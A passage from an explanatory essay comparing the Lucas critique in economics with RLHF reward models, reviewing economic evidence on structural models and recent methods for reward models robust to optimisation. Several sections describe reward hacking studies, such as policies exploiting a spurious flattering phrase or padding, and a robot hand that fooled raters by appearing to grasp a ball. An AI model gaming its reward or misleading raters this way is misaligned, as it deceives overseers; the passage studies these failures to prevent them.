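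However, their proof concerns the best policies in the original environment. The regret of a decision is V(s) − Q(s, a), where V and Q now assume the best possible play from then on, and shaping changes both terms by −h(s). The true and equivalent rewards in the two-button example therefore produce identical regrets, so comparisons based on regret can't distinguish them. Comparisons based on partial return could distinguish them, because a rater would prefer a moment in room X to the moment of pressing A. So the regret account, which seems to describe people better, gives less information about what will happen after the environment changes. Knox and colleagues don't discuss this consequence.

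Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) consider a case closer to RLHF in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. In this case, people judge by regret, but developers fit the model as though people judged by partial return. The developers then learn the negative of regret, called the optimal advantage, and mistake it for a reward. The optimal advantage equals the true reward after shaping, with h set to each state's value under the best policy. In the two-button example, it is 0 for A, −1 for B and 0 in both rooms.

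Using a learned advantage function as a reward does little harm in the original environment. An exact advantage function has the same best policies as the true reward, and in tests on small grids it also made learning faster. Errors in an estimated advantage function can matter when a task has no fixed length. If they give some loop a small positive total, the agent will circle forever, and if every loop has a negative total, it will end the task as soon as it can. Using the function as a reward performed differently from using it as an advantage in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those.

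Knox and colleagues argue that the scores used to train chatbots may be advantages too. Developers usually train a chatbot as if each reply were a separate task, even though the conversation continues. This looks like a mistake if the score is a reward, because it ignores how a reply affects the rest of the conversation, but an advantage already includes those effects.

In that case, the score also contains an old forecast of how users will respond. Suppose an assistant can give a direct answer worth 1 or ask a clarifying question. The question is worth nothing in itself, but 80% of users reply and then get an answer worth 2. Asking is worth 1.6 on average, so a rater who thinks ahead prefers it by 0.6. If the share who reply falls to 30%, asking is worth only 0.6 and the direct answer is better by 0.4, but the reward model still scores asking 0.6 higher. Training could cause this fall if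 it makes the assistant ask so often that users tire of replying.

This is the swapped-rooms problem in a conversation, and it fits Lucas's argument better than the example of padded answers does. The user still wants a good answer, but the score is now wrong because it combined that wish with an expectation about what people would do next. Knox and colleagues do not test what happens when users' responses change, so it is still unclear how often real reward models fail this way. A developer could find out by asking some raters to judge only the reply and others to judge where the conversation is heading, then comparing the two sets of scores after users' habits have shifted.

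### Preferences or mistakes?

Everything so far has assumed that people tend to choose what they prefer. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann questioned this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. If the planner can be anything, any reward is compatible with any behaviour.

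In the two-button example, a person who switches to B when the rooms swap seems to want room X, but she could also hate it and consistently choose what she likes least, or want nothing and press whichever button leads to X out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices for every possible arrangement of rooms, so watching her in more environments can't show which is correct. But whether it would be kind to put her in room X depends on which one is.

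Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the odd accounts. Reversing both the reward and the planner barely lengthens a description, and "she wants to do exactly what she does" is shorter than a realistic account of human desires and biases. They conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and that these can't come from behaviour alone.

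Nobody seriously believes that people always choose what they like least. We have other evidence about their preferences, such as what they say about their choices and how they react to the results, and it seems reasonable to start by assuming that people are fairly competent at simple things. Armstrong and Mindermann could accept this, since they say we need an assumption of this kind. But ruling out absurd planners still leaves more than one sensible explanation of the same choices. Someone who picks the flattering answer every time may enjoy flattery, or may want honest advice and be bad at resisting praise. Both are ordinary descriptions of people, and they call for opposite reward models.

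The tennis study suggests a more practical reply. We can measure people's mistakes where we know what they want, then correct for those mistakes where we don't. For example, developers could give raters questions with known answers, measure how much a confident tone misleads them, and correct for this on other questions. The correction depends on raters making the same kind of mistake on both sets of questions. That is plausible for two questions about history, but less so for a question about history and one about whether to have children.

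Another approach is to model a specific human limitation and estimate it together with the reward. Rawat and Rust describe work by William Hoiles and colleagues on YouTube comments, which assumes that people choose how much attention to give and that attention takes effort. Some patterns of choice would contradict this model, so it can be tested, unlike the claim that people have some planner. It would suit raters who judge answers by their citations because checking takes time. Rawat and Rust add that relatively little work has addressed how to infer rewards from people with limited rationality, or how to tell whether a poor choice comes from false beliefs or from an inability to find the best option.

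## How structural models fared in economics

Since the late 1970s, economists have tried to build models that meet Lucas's demand, so their record is the best guide we have to what a structural model of raters might achieve. It shows how much the old equations shifted when government policy changed, and whether the new models were more stable.

### Did the old equations shift?

The obvious test is October 1979, when the US Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed its operating procedures to bring down inflation. If Lucas was right, relations fitted to earlier data should have shifted. In 1984, Olivier Blanchard found that the change had little direct effect on the Phillips curve until 1982, but a substantial one on the term structure, the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. Perhaps bond traders reacted faster because they lose money as soon as they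 misjudge the central bank, whereas firms and workers often fix prices and wages well in advance.

Ericsson and Irons found almost no evidence for the critique in the articles citing it. They also ran super exogeneity tests on their equation for Britain's demand for money, the subject of Goodhart's original law, and concluded that the critique did not apply to the equation.

*Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) compares a backward-looking model with newer, forward-looking ones on US data from 1966 to 1997. The backward-looking model, like those Lucas criticised, forecasts inflation and output from the recent past. In the forward-looking models, which economists had derived from the decisions of households and firms, inflation and output depend on what people rationally expect to happen next. Estrella and Fuhrer fitted each model to data up to the autumn of 1979, then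 used it to forecast one quarter at a time up to 1997. They also tested whether the coefficients had changed in 1979. The test's p-value is the chance of an apparent change at least as large as the one observed if the coefficients had stayed the same.

| Model | Correlation of forecast and actual inflation after 1979 | p-value for no change in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.93 | 0.35 |
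| Forward-looking | −0.90 | below 0.0001 |
| Forward-looking, with persistent shocks | 0.64 | 0.0015 |

The backward-looking model, the kind Lucas attacked, looked stable, while the forward-looking kind designed to answer him did not. However, the simple forward-looking model failed only because the average levels of inflation and output had shifted, and it fitted so badly that a change in its other coefficients would have been hard to detect. The backward-looking model also failed, with a p-value of 0.019, when Estrella and Fuhrer searched for a break at any date instead of specifying one.

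Still, the Federal Reserve had changed its behaviour a great deal with oddly little effect on the old equations. To find out why, Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated economies where the critique was true by construction, because people had rational expectations and knew the central bank's rule. He ran each economy for 120 quarters under one estimated Federal Reserve rule and 120 under another, fitted backward-looking equations to the results, and used the Chow test, a standard method, to check whether the coefficients had changed. He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules.

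The test found a change in about 6% of samples in the median case and 15.8% at most, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Even when Rudebusch roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, a value he considered extreme, the test never found the change in more than half the samples.

He argued that the test missed the changes because they were small. In one economy, the coefficients on past inflation added up to 0.90 on average under an early rule and 0.73 under a later one. His equations had four lags and a role for output, and when he traced shocks through the whole system, the old and new coefficients gave similar results. The difference would be larger if inflation depended only on its value a quarter earlier, because a coefficient of 0.90 would leave 66% of a shock after a year, and 0.73 would leave 28%.

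If a test detects a real change only 6% of the time, its failure to find one is weak evidence that nothing changed. Rudebusch replied that such tests are not generally weak, since they detect the changes in the Federal Reserve's own rule and in several models with supposedly deep parameters. That shows only that they can detect large changes. More usefully, he concludes that a reduced-form relation can be unstable in principle and still be good enough in practice, at least for changes in government policy of the size seen before. He accepts that it might not be suitable for judging policies outside that experience.

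Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argue that the usual tests miss changes because they assume that the unexplained noise in the equations stayed the same, when it shrank because the economy became calmer in the 1980s. Suppose an economist tests whether a slope changed between two equally long periods, and both the noise and the explanatory variable had twice the standard deviation in the first. The slope's standard error is then the same in each period. If it is 1, the change in slope has a standard error of 1.41, but a test that averages the noise over both periods makes it 1.77. The test would therefore put an estimated change of 3 at 1.7 standard errors and miss it, although the change is significant at the correct figure of 2.1.

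Once Lubik and Surico allowed for the change in noise, they found evidence of the critique in both artificial and real US data. In their artificial economy, unlike in Rudebusch's, the Federal Reserve of the 1970s responded so weakly to inflation that many different outcomes were consistent with rational expectations, and Volcker's policy removed this indeterminacy. Rudebusch had raised the responses in two of his early rules by about 30% because the estimated values would have made his economies unstable. So the two sides disagree about both statistics and how bad policy was in the 1970s.

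### Did the deep parameters stay fixed?

Lucas's remedy depends on parameters that government policy does not change. Besides Estrella and Fuhrer's result, Rudebusch cites two studies that rejected stability in models built to have such parameters. One tested an equation for firms' investment plans, and the other tested a complete model of an economy with optimising households and firms.

In 2007, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez let the parameters of a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model drift over time and found strong evidence that some of them did. A DSGE model is the standard kind of structural model in macroeconomics, in which households and firms plan ahead, random shocks hit the economy, and all markets are solved together. The parameters describing how firms and households set prices and wages moved with inflation.

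Many structural models assume, following Guillermo Calvo's 1983 paper, that each firm has a fixed chance of changing its price in any quarter. If the chance is one in four, a price lasts a year on average. At 2% inflation, a price loses about 2% of its real value in a year, which a firm might tolerate. At 50% inflation, it loses a third, and few firms would wait that long to change it. The chance of a price change therefore depends partly on government policy, although the model treats it as given.

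In 2013, Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide simulated an economy of many different households under various tax and spending policies, then fitted a model with a single representative household to the data. The model's estimates of tastes and technology changed with the policy, even though the households' tastes had not.

In a simple example, a hundred people can each earn 10 before tax, and each works only if take-home pay is above a personal minimum. Sixty have a low minimum, ten have minimums spread evenly between 7 and 9, and thirty have minimums spread evenly between 9 and 10. Raising the tax from zero to 10% makes thirty people stop working, so each point of tax seems to eliminate three jobs. An economist who treats this response as the typical worker's taste for leisure will forecast that a further rise to 20% reduces employment from 70 to 40. It falls only to 65, because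 only five people have minimums between 8 and 9. A reward model that gives a single score for raters who disagree can have the same weakness.

Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, note that economists still argue about whether Calvo's assumption and long-term wage contracts are invariant to policy. Older models have not disappeared. The French Treasury, for example, used a DSGE model alongside one that did not explicitly model individual decisions. Lawrence Klein, who had built many of the models Lucas attacked, proposed studying how people form expectations instead of assuming that they form them rationally. This was an alternative to both ignoring expectations and deriving them from theory, and it may suit raters well because developers can ask them what they expect.

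### Structural and learned models under new rules

A benchmark from July 2026 compares structural economics with modern machine learning. In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) trained neural networks and simpler statistical models to forecast eight artificial economies one period ahead. He then changed the government policy and measured the forecast errors in units of each variable's usual standard deviation.

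The learned models' errors depended on how far the new policy moved the economy from the conditions in the training data. In one economy, lowering the cost of starting a firm increased the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4, well outside the training data, and a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) had an average error of 15.1. In another, a central bank doubled its response to inflation, but the economy stayed close to the training conditions and the same type of network had an error of only 0.19. People in the second economy had also adjusted to the new rule, so the change in their behaviour alone did not cause a large error. This fits Rudebusch's results and resembles the reward-model experiments in which extrapolation seemed to be the main cause of failure.

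Xu then trained the same networks on data from a range of policies, keeping the amount of data fixed. The transformer's error fell from 15.1 to 0.30 in the first economy, but only from 0.19 to 0.14 in the second.

However, the structural models generated all the data, including the test data, so their answers were correct by definition. The wider training data also covered the range of policies used in the test. Xu acknowledges both points, saying that the artificial data can be confidently wrong if a real economy differs from the model, and that the study still needs a comparison with wider data from a source other than a structural model. The benchmark therefore measures how much a correct simulator would help, but doesn't test whether economists have one.

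A structural model with the right theory can still lose to a learned one if its approximations are poor. In the same study, Xu simplified one of the true models by treating its relations as straight lines, a common shortcut, and tested it on shocks five times the usual size. The simplified model's error was 0.80, compared with 0.37 for a simple neural network that had never seen such shocks.

### Predictions that came true

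The best evidence for structural models comes from forecasts that economists could check against real behaviour. *The Limits of Inference with Theory* (Rust, 2014) reviews several of these forecasts. Rust builds structural models himself, including the model of bus engine replacement that extended McFadden's formula, and his review is sympathetic but not generous about the results.

Rust's leading example is Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families to keep their children in school. The government tested it in a randomised trial. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) estimated a model of schooling and fertility using data only from the control group, which received no payments, and then predicted how the payments would affect the families offered them. Rust calls the forecasts reasonably accurate.

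Data without a subsidy could predict the effect of one because going to school already had a price, the wage the child could have earned. Suppose a child can earn 100 a month and the subsidy for attending school is 40. The family gets 40 if the child goes to school and 100 if the child works. A family with 40 more in other income, whose child could earn only 60, faces the same choice without a subsidy. If the control group includes families like that, researchers can use their decisions to predict what the subsidy would do, provided that families treat the subsidy like any other money.

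In the second example, a large American company offered its workers a temporary bonus for retiring. Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise (1992) found that structural models predicted the response much more accurately than reduced-form models did. Suppose a worker's pension is worth 300 if she leaves now, and staying another year is worth 10 more to her. A bonus of 30 for leaving this year makes retiring better by 20. In an equation that relates past retirements to total pension wealth, the bonus would be only a 10% rise in wealth, so the equation might predict a small response. As with Lucas's temporary tax credit, the deadline matters more than the size of the payment.

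Rust considers a study of contact lens salespeople by Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair (2011) the most convincing practical success. Their model showed that the best salespeople slacked off once they reached the ceiling on their commission. The company followed Misra and Nair's recommendation to remove the ceiling and lower the sales quota. Its salespeople responded as predicted, and revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year.

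Rust and Sungjin Cho's model of a car rental company showed that it could make more money by keeping its cars longer and renting out the older ones at a discount. The company tried this in a controlled experiment, and profits rose by more than the model had predicted. But the company then went back to its old policy. Rust suspects that managers didn't want to explain the change to the firm that had just bought the company.

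These successes are few for nearly four decades of work, as Rust acknowledges. In each case, a small number of people made a well-defined choice with money at stake, and the new incentive changed quantities that had already varied for them. The macroeconomic models that did badly had to describe everyone at once. Rating an AI answer is a small, well-defined choice like those in the successful cases, but raters usually have little money at stake in getting it right.

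### Experiments or models?

Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke defended the turn from structural models to experiments. They argued in 2010 that empirical economics had become more credible mainly through better research designs, which use experiments and events that assign people to different treatments almost at random. Rust quotes them complaining of a "distressing lack of robustness to changes in key assumptions" in the older work.

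One of their main pieces of evidence was a 1986 study by Robert LaLonde, who used standard econometric methods to try to reproduce the result of a randomised trial of a job training programme. His estimates typically differed considerably from the trial's, and he doubted that statistical tests would have led a researcher to the right one. James Heckman and Joseph Hotz replied in 1989 that such tests did help. When they discarded the models that failed to fit data from before the programme, the remaining models came close to the experimental result.

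Keane argues in *Structural vs. Atheoretic Approaches to Econometrics* that experimental work needs as many assumptions as structural work but leaves them unstated. His main example is Angrist's 1990 study of the Vietnam draft lottery, which assigned young men numbers at random and made those with low numbers eligible for the draft. Angrist used the lottery to estimate that military service reduced white men's later earnings by about 15%.

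Keane uses a simple example to show how hard such a figure is to interpret. In the example, everyone would earn 100 without military service. A fifth of men would gain 20 from serving and always volunteer. The rest would lose 20 and serve only if drafted, which happens to 20% of those eligible.

| | Eligible for the draft | Not eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Share who serve | 36% | 20% |
| Average earnings | 100.8 | 104 |

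The standard estimate divides the difference in earnings, −3.2, by the difference in the share who serve, 0.16, which gives a loss of 20. But if the army took men at random, the average loss would be 12, because some of them would gain from serving.

Keane says the estimate greatly exaggerates the average effect. A defender of experiments could reply that 20 is exactly right for the men who served only because of the lottery, and so for a government that plans to hold the same lottery again. But it is wrong for a government that plans to make everyone serve. Even with randomisation, the estimate is, in Hurwicz's terms, structural for the first intervention but not for the second.

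His other objections are harder to answer. The lottery can't show whether veterans earned less because of interrupted schooling, lost work experience or injuries, and a government designing a new form of service would want to know which. Drawing a low number may also have changed men's behaviour even if the army never called them up, since a man who expects to be drafted has less reason to train for a career. Lucas described the same kind of response to expectations, and it can happen even in a perfectly randomised study.

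Wolpin made the case for theory in a 2013 book. Rust largely agrees, but doubts that either side can claim many practical successes. When Rust asked Charles Manski, a prominent sceptic of strong assumptions, for a clear case in which econometrics had improved government policy, Manski could not easily think of one. Keane concedes that structural economists need to put much more effort into checking their models.

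The Progresa study suggests how trials and structural models can work together. The trial measured the effect of one subsidy. Once the model had predicted that effect correctly, researchers could use it with more confidence to estimate the effects of subsidies nobody had tried. Developers could similarly fit a model of raters' behaviour on one group and test its predictions on another group with different pay, time limits or instructions.

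### Rust's four limits

Rust complains that Wolpin's book leaves out the limits of using theory. He lists four, which apply to human preferences about AI outputs to different degrees.

The first is that there may be no policy-invariant parameters. A 1983 study by Robert Moffitt showed that shame about claiming could explain why only 69% of eligible American families took part in the main welfare programme. An economist can make a model fit by adding a parameter for this stigma, but politicians can increase stigma by portraying claimants as cheats. Rust admits that his own models can explain the full drop in disability claims under the Reagan administration only if stigma rose. In comments on the review, Wolpin conceded that some of his forecasts, such as the effect of time limits on welfare, would not be credible if the new policy changed the stigma. Rust warns that a future Lucas could use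 this argument against structural models.

This limit carries over fully when the true reward is the user's welfare. How people feel about taking personal advice from an AI system is much like stigma, and a widely used assistant can change it. The limit is less of a problem for a rater's label on a given text, which probably won't change much during a single training run.

The curse of dimensionality is Rust's name, borrowed from the mathematician Richard Bellman, for the way that a problem's difficulty explodes as it gains variables. If each variable can take ten values, a model with three variables has 1,000 possible states and a model with ten has 10 billion. Someone who plans ahead has to consider all of them, at least in the worst case. Data run short too. For a smooth relation with d variables and no assumed formula, the typical error shrinks in proportion to

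n^(−2/(4 + d))

where n is the number of observations. Halving the error takes about 6 times as much data with one variable and 128 times as much with ten.

Neural networks have eased this problem considerably since Rust wrote. Xu describes a fast-growing body of work that uses them to solve large economic models, and reward models routinely score texts too complex to describe with ten variables. The limit therefore matters little for judging single answers, but it could matter a great deal for modelling how a user's beliefs and habits develop over months of conversation, where there are far more possible histories than data.

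Rust considers the most fundamental limit to be non-identification, which means that different preferences explain the same choices equally well. An experiment can rule out some of the explanations, but several may correctly predict behaviour under both the old and new policies, yet make different predictions for a third.

His answer is to make an assumption and state it openly. He cites a 1995 experiment by Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether, who asked people to guess which of two bingo cages a sample of balls had come from. They allowed for only a limited list of guessing rules, plus random errors, because they would have learned nothing from the data if they had allowed for every possible rule. The largest group of people combined the sample with the prior odds as Bayes' rule requires. The next largest ignored the prior odds and chose the cage that looked most like the sample.

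Non-identification is a problem for AI preferences too, though a milder one for single answers. Developers also have an advantage over most economists because they can run as many experiments on raters as they can pay for. They could adapt the bingo study to sort raters into those who check sources, those who count them and those who judge answers by length.

The last limit is that a model may have many equilibria, meaning sets of choices in which each person does the best they can given what the others do. Todd and Wolpin had this problem in a later model of effort in classrooms, where a student may work hard only if others do. A class of N students can have up to 2^N equilibria, or more than 33 million for a class of 25. With an extra assumption about how students differ, the number to check falls to 26. Even an economist who knows everyone's preferences exactly may be unable to predict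 from theory which equilibrium will occur, or whether a new government policy will move people from one to another.

This hardly affects a rater who judges a text on their own, but it would affect raters whose pay depends on agreeing with one another. If most of them favour long answers, each earns more by favouring long answers too, and the same is true of short ones. Their choices would then show which habit the group had settled on, and a change in the policy's answers could shift the group to the other habit without changing what any rater thinks is good.

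## Attempts at reward models that survive optimisation

Since 2025, researchers have proposed many reward models meant to keep working when a new policy writes the answers. Each assumes that something stays the same under some change, so we can judge it by Hurwicz's definition, asking what is invariant and to which interventions. The type of test matters too. Some researchers trained a policy on their reward model, some used it only for best-of-n sampling, and some only measured its accuracy on held-out comparisons.

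### Making the score ignore a feature

One approach is to name a feature that should not affect the score, such as length, and train the reward model to ignore it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, call this goal counterfactual invariance. Changing only an answer's length, for example, should not change its score.

Checking this directly would take many pairs of answers that differ only in length, which are hard to produce, so Wang and colleagues use a weaker condition. They group answers by length and add a penalty to the usual loss when the distribution of scores differs between groups. Another version applies the penalty separately to the answers raters preferred and those they rejected.

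They tested both versions by training policies with reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they put "Yes, you are right." at the start of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. For 93% of the test questions, a policy trained on an ordinary reward model then used the phrase in all 50 of its sampled answers. The single penalty cut that share to 63%, and the separate penalties cut it to 20%. But the question template had the user suggest the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The experiment shows that the method can remove a phrase, which is easier than getting an assistant to contradict a mistaken user.

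Neither the single penalty nor the separate ones always did better. Wang and colleagues also trained policies to classify reviews, using data in which every positive review mentioned one theme, such as a film's music. On film reviews that mentioned the theme, average accuracy was 74% with an ordinary reward model, 88% with the single penalty and 58% with the separate ones. On shoe reviews, the separate penalties did best.

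The weaker condition can also penalise a correct reward model. In the padding example, length is effort plus padding, and quality equals effort. Careful answers are longer on average, so even perfect scores would differ between length groups. A score based on effort and padding would satisfy the condition only if it were proportional to effort minus padding. Adding 2 units of effort and 3 of padding would then lower an answer's score by 1, although its quality would rise by 2. Wang and colleagues derive their condition from a causal diagram that excludes such cases, but real answers often resemble them.

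### Editing the data

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, ask for a list of what should matter instead of what should not. Their method, Crome, works as follows, using the question about South Africa's president as an example:

1. A language model lists the qualities that ought to determine how good an answer is, such as accuracy and relevance.
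2. It rewrites answers to change one quality at a time. For example, it might put the wrong name in the Ramaphosa answer but keep the advice to check a recent source. The original gets the label "better". The model also improves weak answers in the same way.
3. The developers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question, such as how to boil an egg, and label each pair a tie. Neither answer is any use there, so differences in length or style should not earn credit.
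4. They keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. They train the final reward model on the original and new pairs together.

Ordinary pairs use the Bradley-Terry loss. If d is the difference between the two scores, each tied pair adds

−½ · [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where σ(d) is the Bradley-Terry probability for a score difference of d. The term is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. (Srivastava and colleagues print the term with an extra minus sign, which would push tied scores apart.)

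Srivastava and colleagues state their invariance assumption unusually clearly. They assume that the relation between the listed qualities and the true reward would stay the same if the whole process were repeated with a different labeller or source of answers, although the links between those qualities and features such as length might change. Replacing the policy is one way of changing the source of answers.

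With a 9-billion-parameter model, Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, from 81.2% to 87.8%. It also did better than an earlier data-editing method on 21 of 23 kinds of rewriting that preserve meaning. Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome under optimisation only with best-of-n sampling. When each reward model selected from 4 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's selection 28% of the time and the ordinary reward model's 14% of the time, and the rest were ties. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. Crome won about 67% of the untied comparisons in both cases, so its relative advantage did not grow with the number of answers.

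The tied pairs are useful because they include whatever irrelevant differences occur between answers, without anyone having to name them. But they can't include a trick that only a later policy discovers. A reward model could also learn to ignore length when an answer is off topic but still reward length when the answer is relevant. The theoretical analysis assumes that changing a real quality never changes an irrelevant feature, yet Srivastava and colleagues note that making an answer clearer can change its length.

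### Splitting the model's representation

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the network's internal representation of an answer into two parts without naming any features. Only one of them, the "causal" part, determines the score. A second network is trained to predict raters' preferences from the other part, and training changes the representation to make that prediction fail. The score should then not depend on anything represented only in the other part.

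It isn't clear why this would keep length from affecting the score. If raters tended to choose longer answers, length helps to predict their preferences, so training the second network pushes information about length into the part that sets the score. A separate limit on how much information that part can hold may counteract this. In the mathematics experiments, the average score hardly varied with length.

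Yang and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning and checked their final answers to mathematics problems. The starting policy got 67% right on problems like those in its training data. Training on an ordinary reward model raised this to 68%, and training on theirs raised it to 74%. Accuracy fell during training with the other reward models but not with theirs. One of those models, InfoRM, also tries to filter out irrelevant information. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons was only about 2 points below the ordinary reward model's, so a developer who looked only at those comparisons would not have expected the policy trained on it to get just 48% of the problems right.

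Other methods have had narrower tests. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) measures how well the question can be predicted from an answer to give more weight to relevance. This raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.6% over an ordinary model of the same size. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) restricts the score to a small number of non-negative factors, which weakened the score's correlation with length on difficult held-out comparisons.

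### When both features matter

Removing irrelevant features doesn't help when a reward model doesn't separate two relevant ones. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) defined a true reward that weighted truthfulness at ¼ and instruction-following at ¾. They trained reward models on datasets with different degrees of correlation between the two qualities, then tested them on new comparisons, some from similar data and some in which the correlation was negative.

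| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

In the full dataset that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar drew on, the correlation was 0.63. They did not train a policy, but training could easily weaken such a correlation, for example by making answers follow instructions more closely without making them more truthful.

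Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that comparisons identify raters' preferences over new texts if the reward depends only on certain features and every combination of those features occurs in the data. These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. It helps to vary one thing independently of the rest, as in the market example, where a varying tax revealed the demand curve. They therefore recommend designing the comparisons instead of collecting whatever users supply. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests assigning answer templates at random, so that format varies independently of content. This would show how much raters respond to format alone.

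### Separating values from beliefs

The methods above take raters' choices at face value, while another group of methods tries to infer what raters thought they were judging. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes moved in front of the ball without touching it, and people watching the video approved. If developers knew that the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could treat the approval as approval of grasping.

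In Lang and Forré's model, the rater gives each feature a fixed value, and her rating is

the sum over features of (how far she believes the feature is present) × (its value to her)

Suppose a rater gives 5 to an answer she thinks is correct and clear, and 2 to one she thinks is clear but wrong, so correctness is worth 3 to her and clarity 2. If the first answer is actually wrong, its true value is 2, and developers can correct her rating without asking her again. But if she believes that every clear answer is correct, developers can learn from her ratings only that the two qualities are worth 5 together. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if her beliefs cover enough combinations of features.

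This is the closest of these methods to Lucas's remedy, because it keeps values fixed while beliefs change. It is also the least tested, since the paper is purely theoretical. Developers would need to know what raters believed, and they would need to know which features a new answer really has in order to score it. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large AI models for this. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) makes a related argument about hidden facts, such as a user's goals. A reward model given only the current text can't distinguish situations that differ only in these facts, but estimates of the facts help only if they are accurate enough.

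Raters also have beliefs about what the AI system can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose arriving by the cliff road is worth 10, arriving by the safe road is worth 6, and going over the edge is worth −50. If the car would go over the edge 1% of the time, the cliff road is worth 9.4 on average. At 10%, it is worth 4, and the safe road is better. A rater with fixed values should therefore choose differently depending on how well they believe the car drives.

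In their human study, Dandekar and colleagues significantly changed people's preferences by changing what they believed about the system's abilities. They also trained policies on artificial preferences and found that assuming a perfect system often gave worse results than assuming a realistic one. They recommend bringing raters' beliefs closer to what the system will be able to do after training. This should improve the next policy, but the labels will still depend on what raters expect the system to be able to do. If the car later learns to drive better, its reward model will still favour the safe road. A more durable approach would be to record what raters believed and estimate their values separately.

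Raters also differ in what they are trying to judge. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a dataset in which people judging helpfulness had mostly written ordinary requests, while people judging harmlessness had tried to provoke dangerous answers. When the training data had no exceptions to this pattern, every reward model they trained was right less than 55% of the time on the missing combinations, such as the harmlessness of answers to ordinary requests. Giving the network a separate output for each aim helped considerably, but only if the training data included some of these combinations.

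### Changing the rater to fit the model

Developers can train raters to fit the model rather than change the model to fit the raters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a delivery game on a grid. Players lost 1 point for each move and earned 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. The researchers taught all participants these values, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes. Each experiment had a control group, a group steered towards judging partial return (the points collected on the route) and a group steered towards judging regret (how far the decisions fell short of the best ones).

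Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues steered people's choices between paths by showing them each path's partial return or regret, by training them to calculate it, or by changing only the question. In the last case, the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers then fitted a reward to each group's choices and computed the best policy for that reward.

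| Intervention | Target | Did choices move towards the target? | Did the learned reward give better policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the figures | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | Yes | No |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
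| Changing the question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes |

Showing the figures isn't practical outside an experiment, because it requires already knowing the true reward. The other experiments had only 9 or 10 people in each group. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question meant to steer people towards a third way of judging moved them significantly towards regret instead.

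By Hurwicz's definition, these interventions improve the measurement but do not make the learned reward structural. The values stayed the same because the researchers had taught them, and nobody tested whether trained raters would keep judging the same way when a new policy produced the routes. The table also shows that a closer fit between people's choices and the model doesn't guarantee a better reward. People trained to judge partial return did so, but the reward learned from their choices led to worse policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identification problem described earlier, in which comparing equal-length routes can't reveal a constant added to every step.

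The choice of measurement still matters because judgements of partial return can reveal things that judgements of regret can't, as in the two-button example. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both, because partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, while regret shows that buying a ticket is a bad idea.

Outside a game, raters have no table of points to work from. Someone judging advice about a divorce may be consistent because she has learned a procedure for doing so, whatever she thought before. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments by Treiman and others in which people changed their judgements when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own views to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. So telling raters how developers will use their choices can change those choices.

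### Are written criteria more stable?

Rubrics and written principles state the reasons for a score. A criterion such as "the cited source supports the claim" means the same thing whichever policy wrote the answer, so it seems more invariant than a score fitted to comparisons. But the reward comes from a person or model applying the criterion, whose verdicts can depend on the policy.

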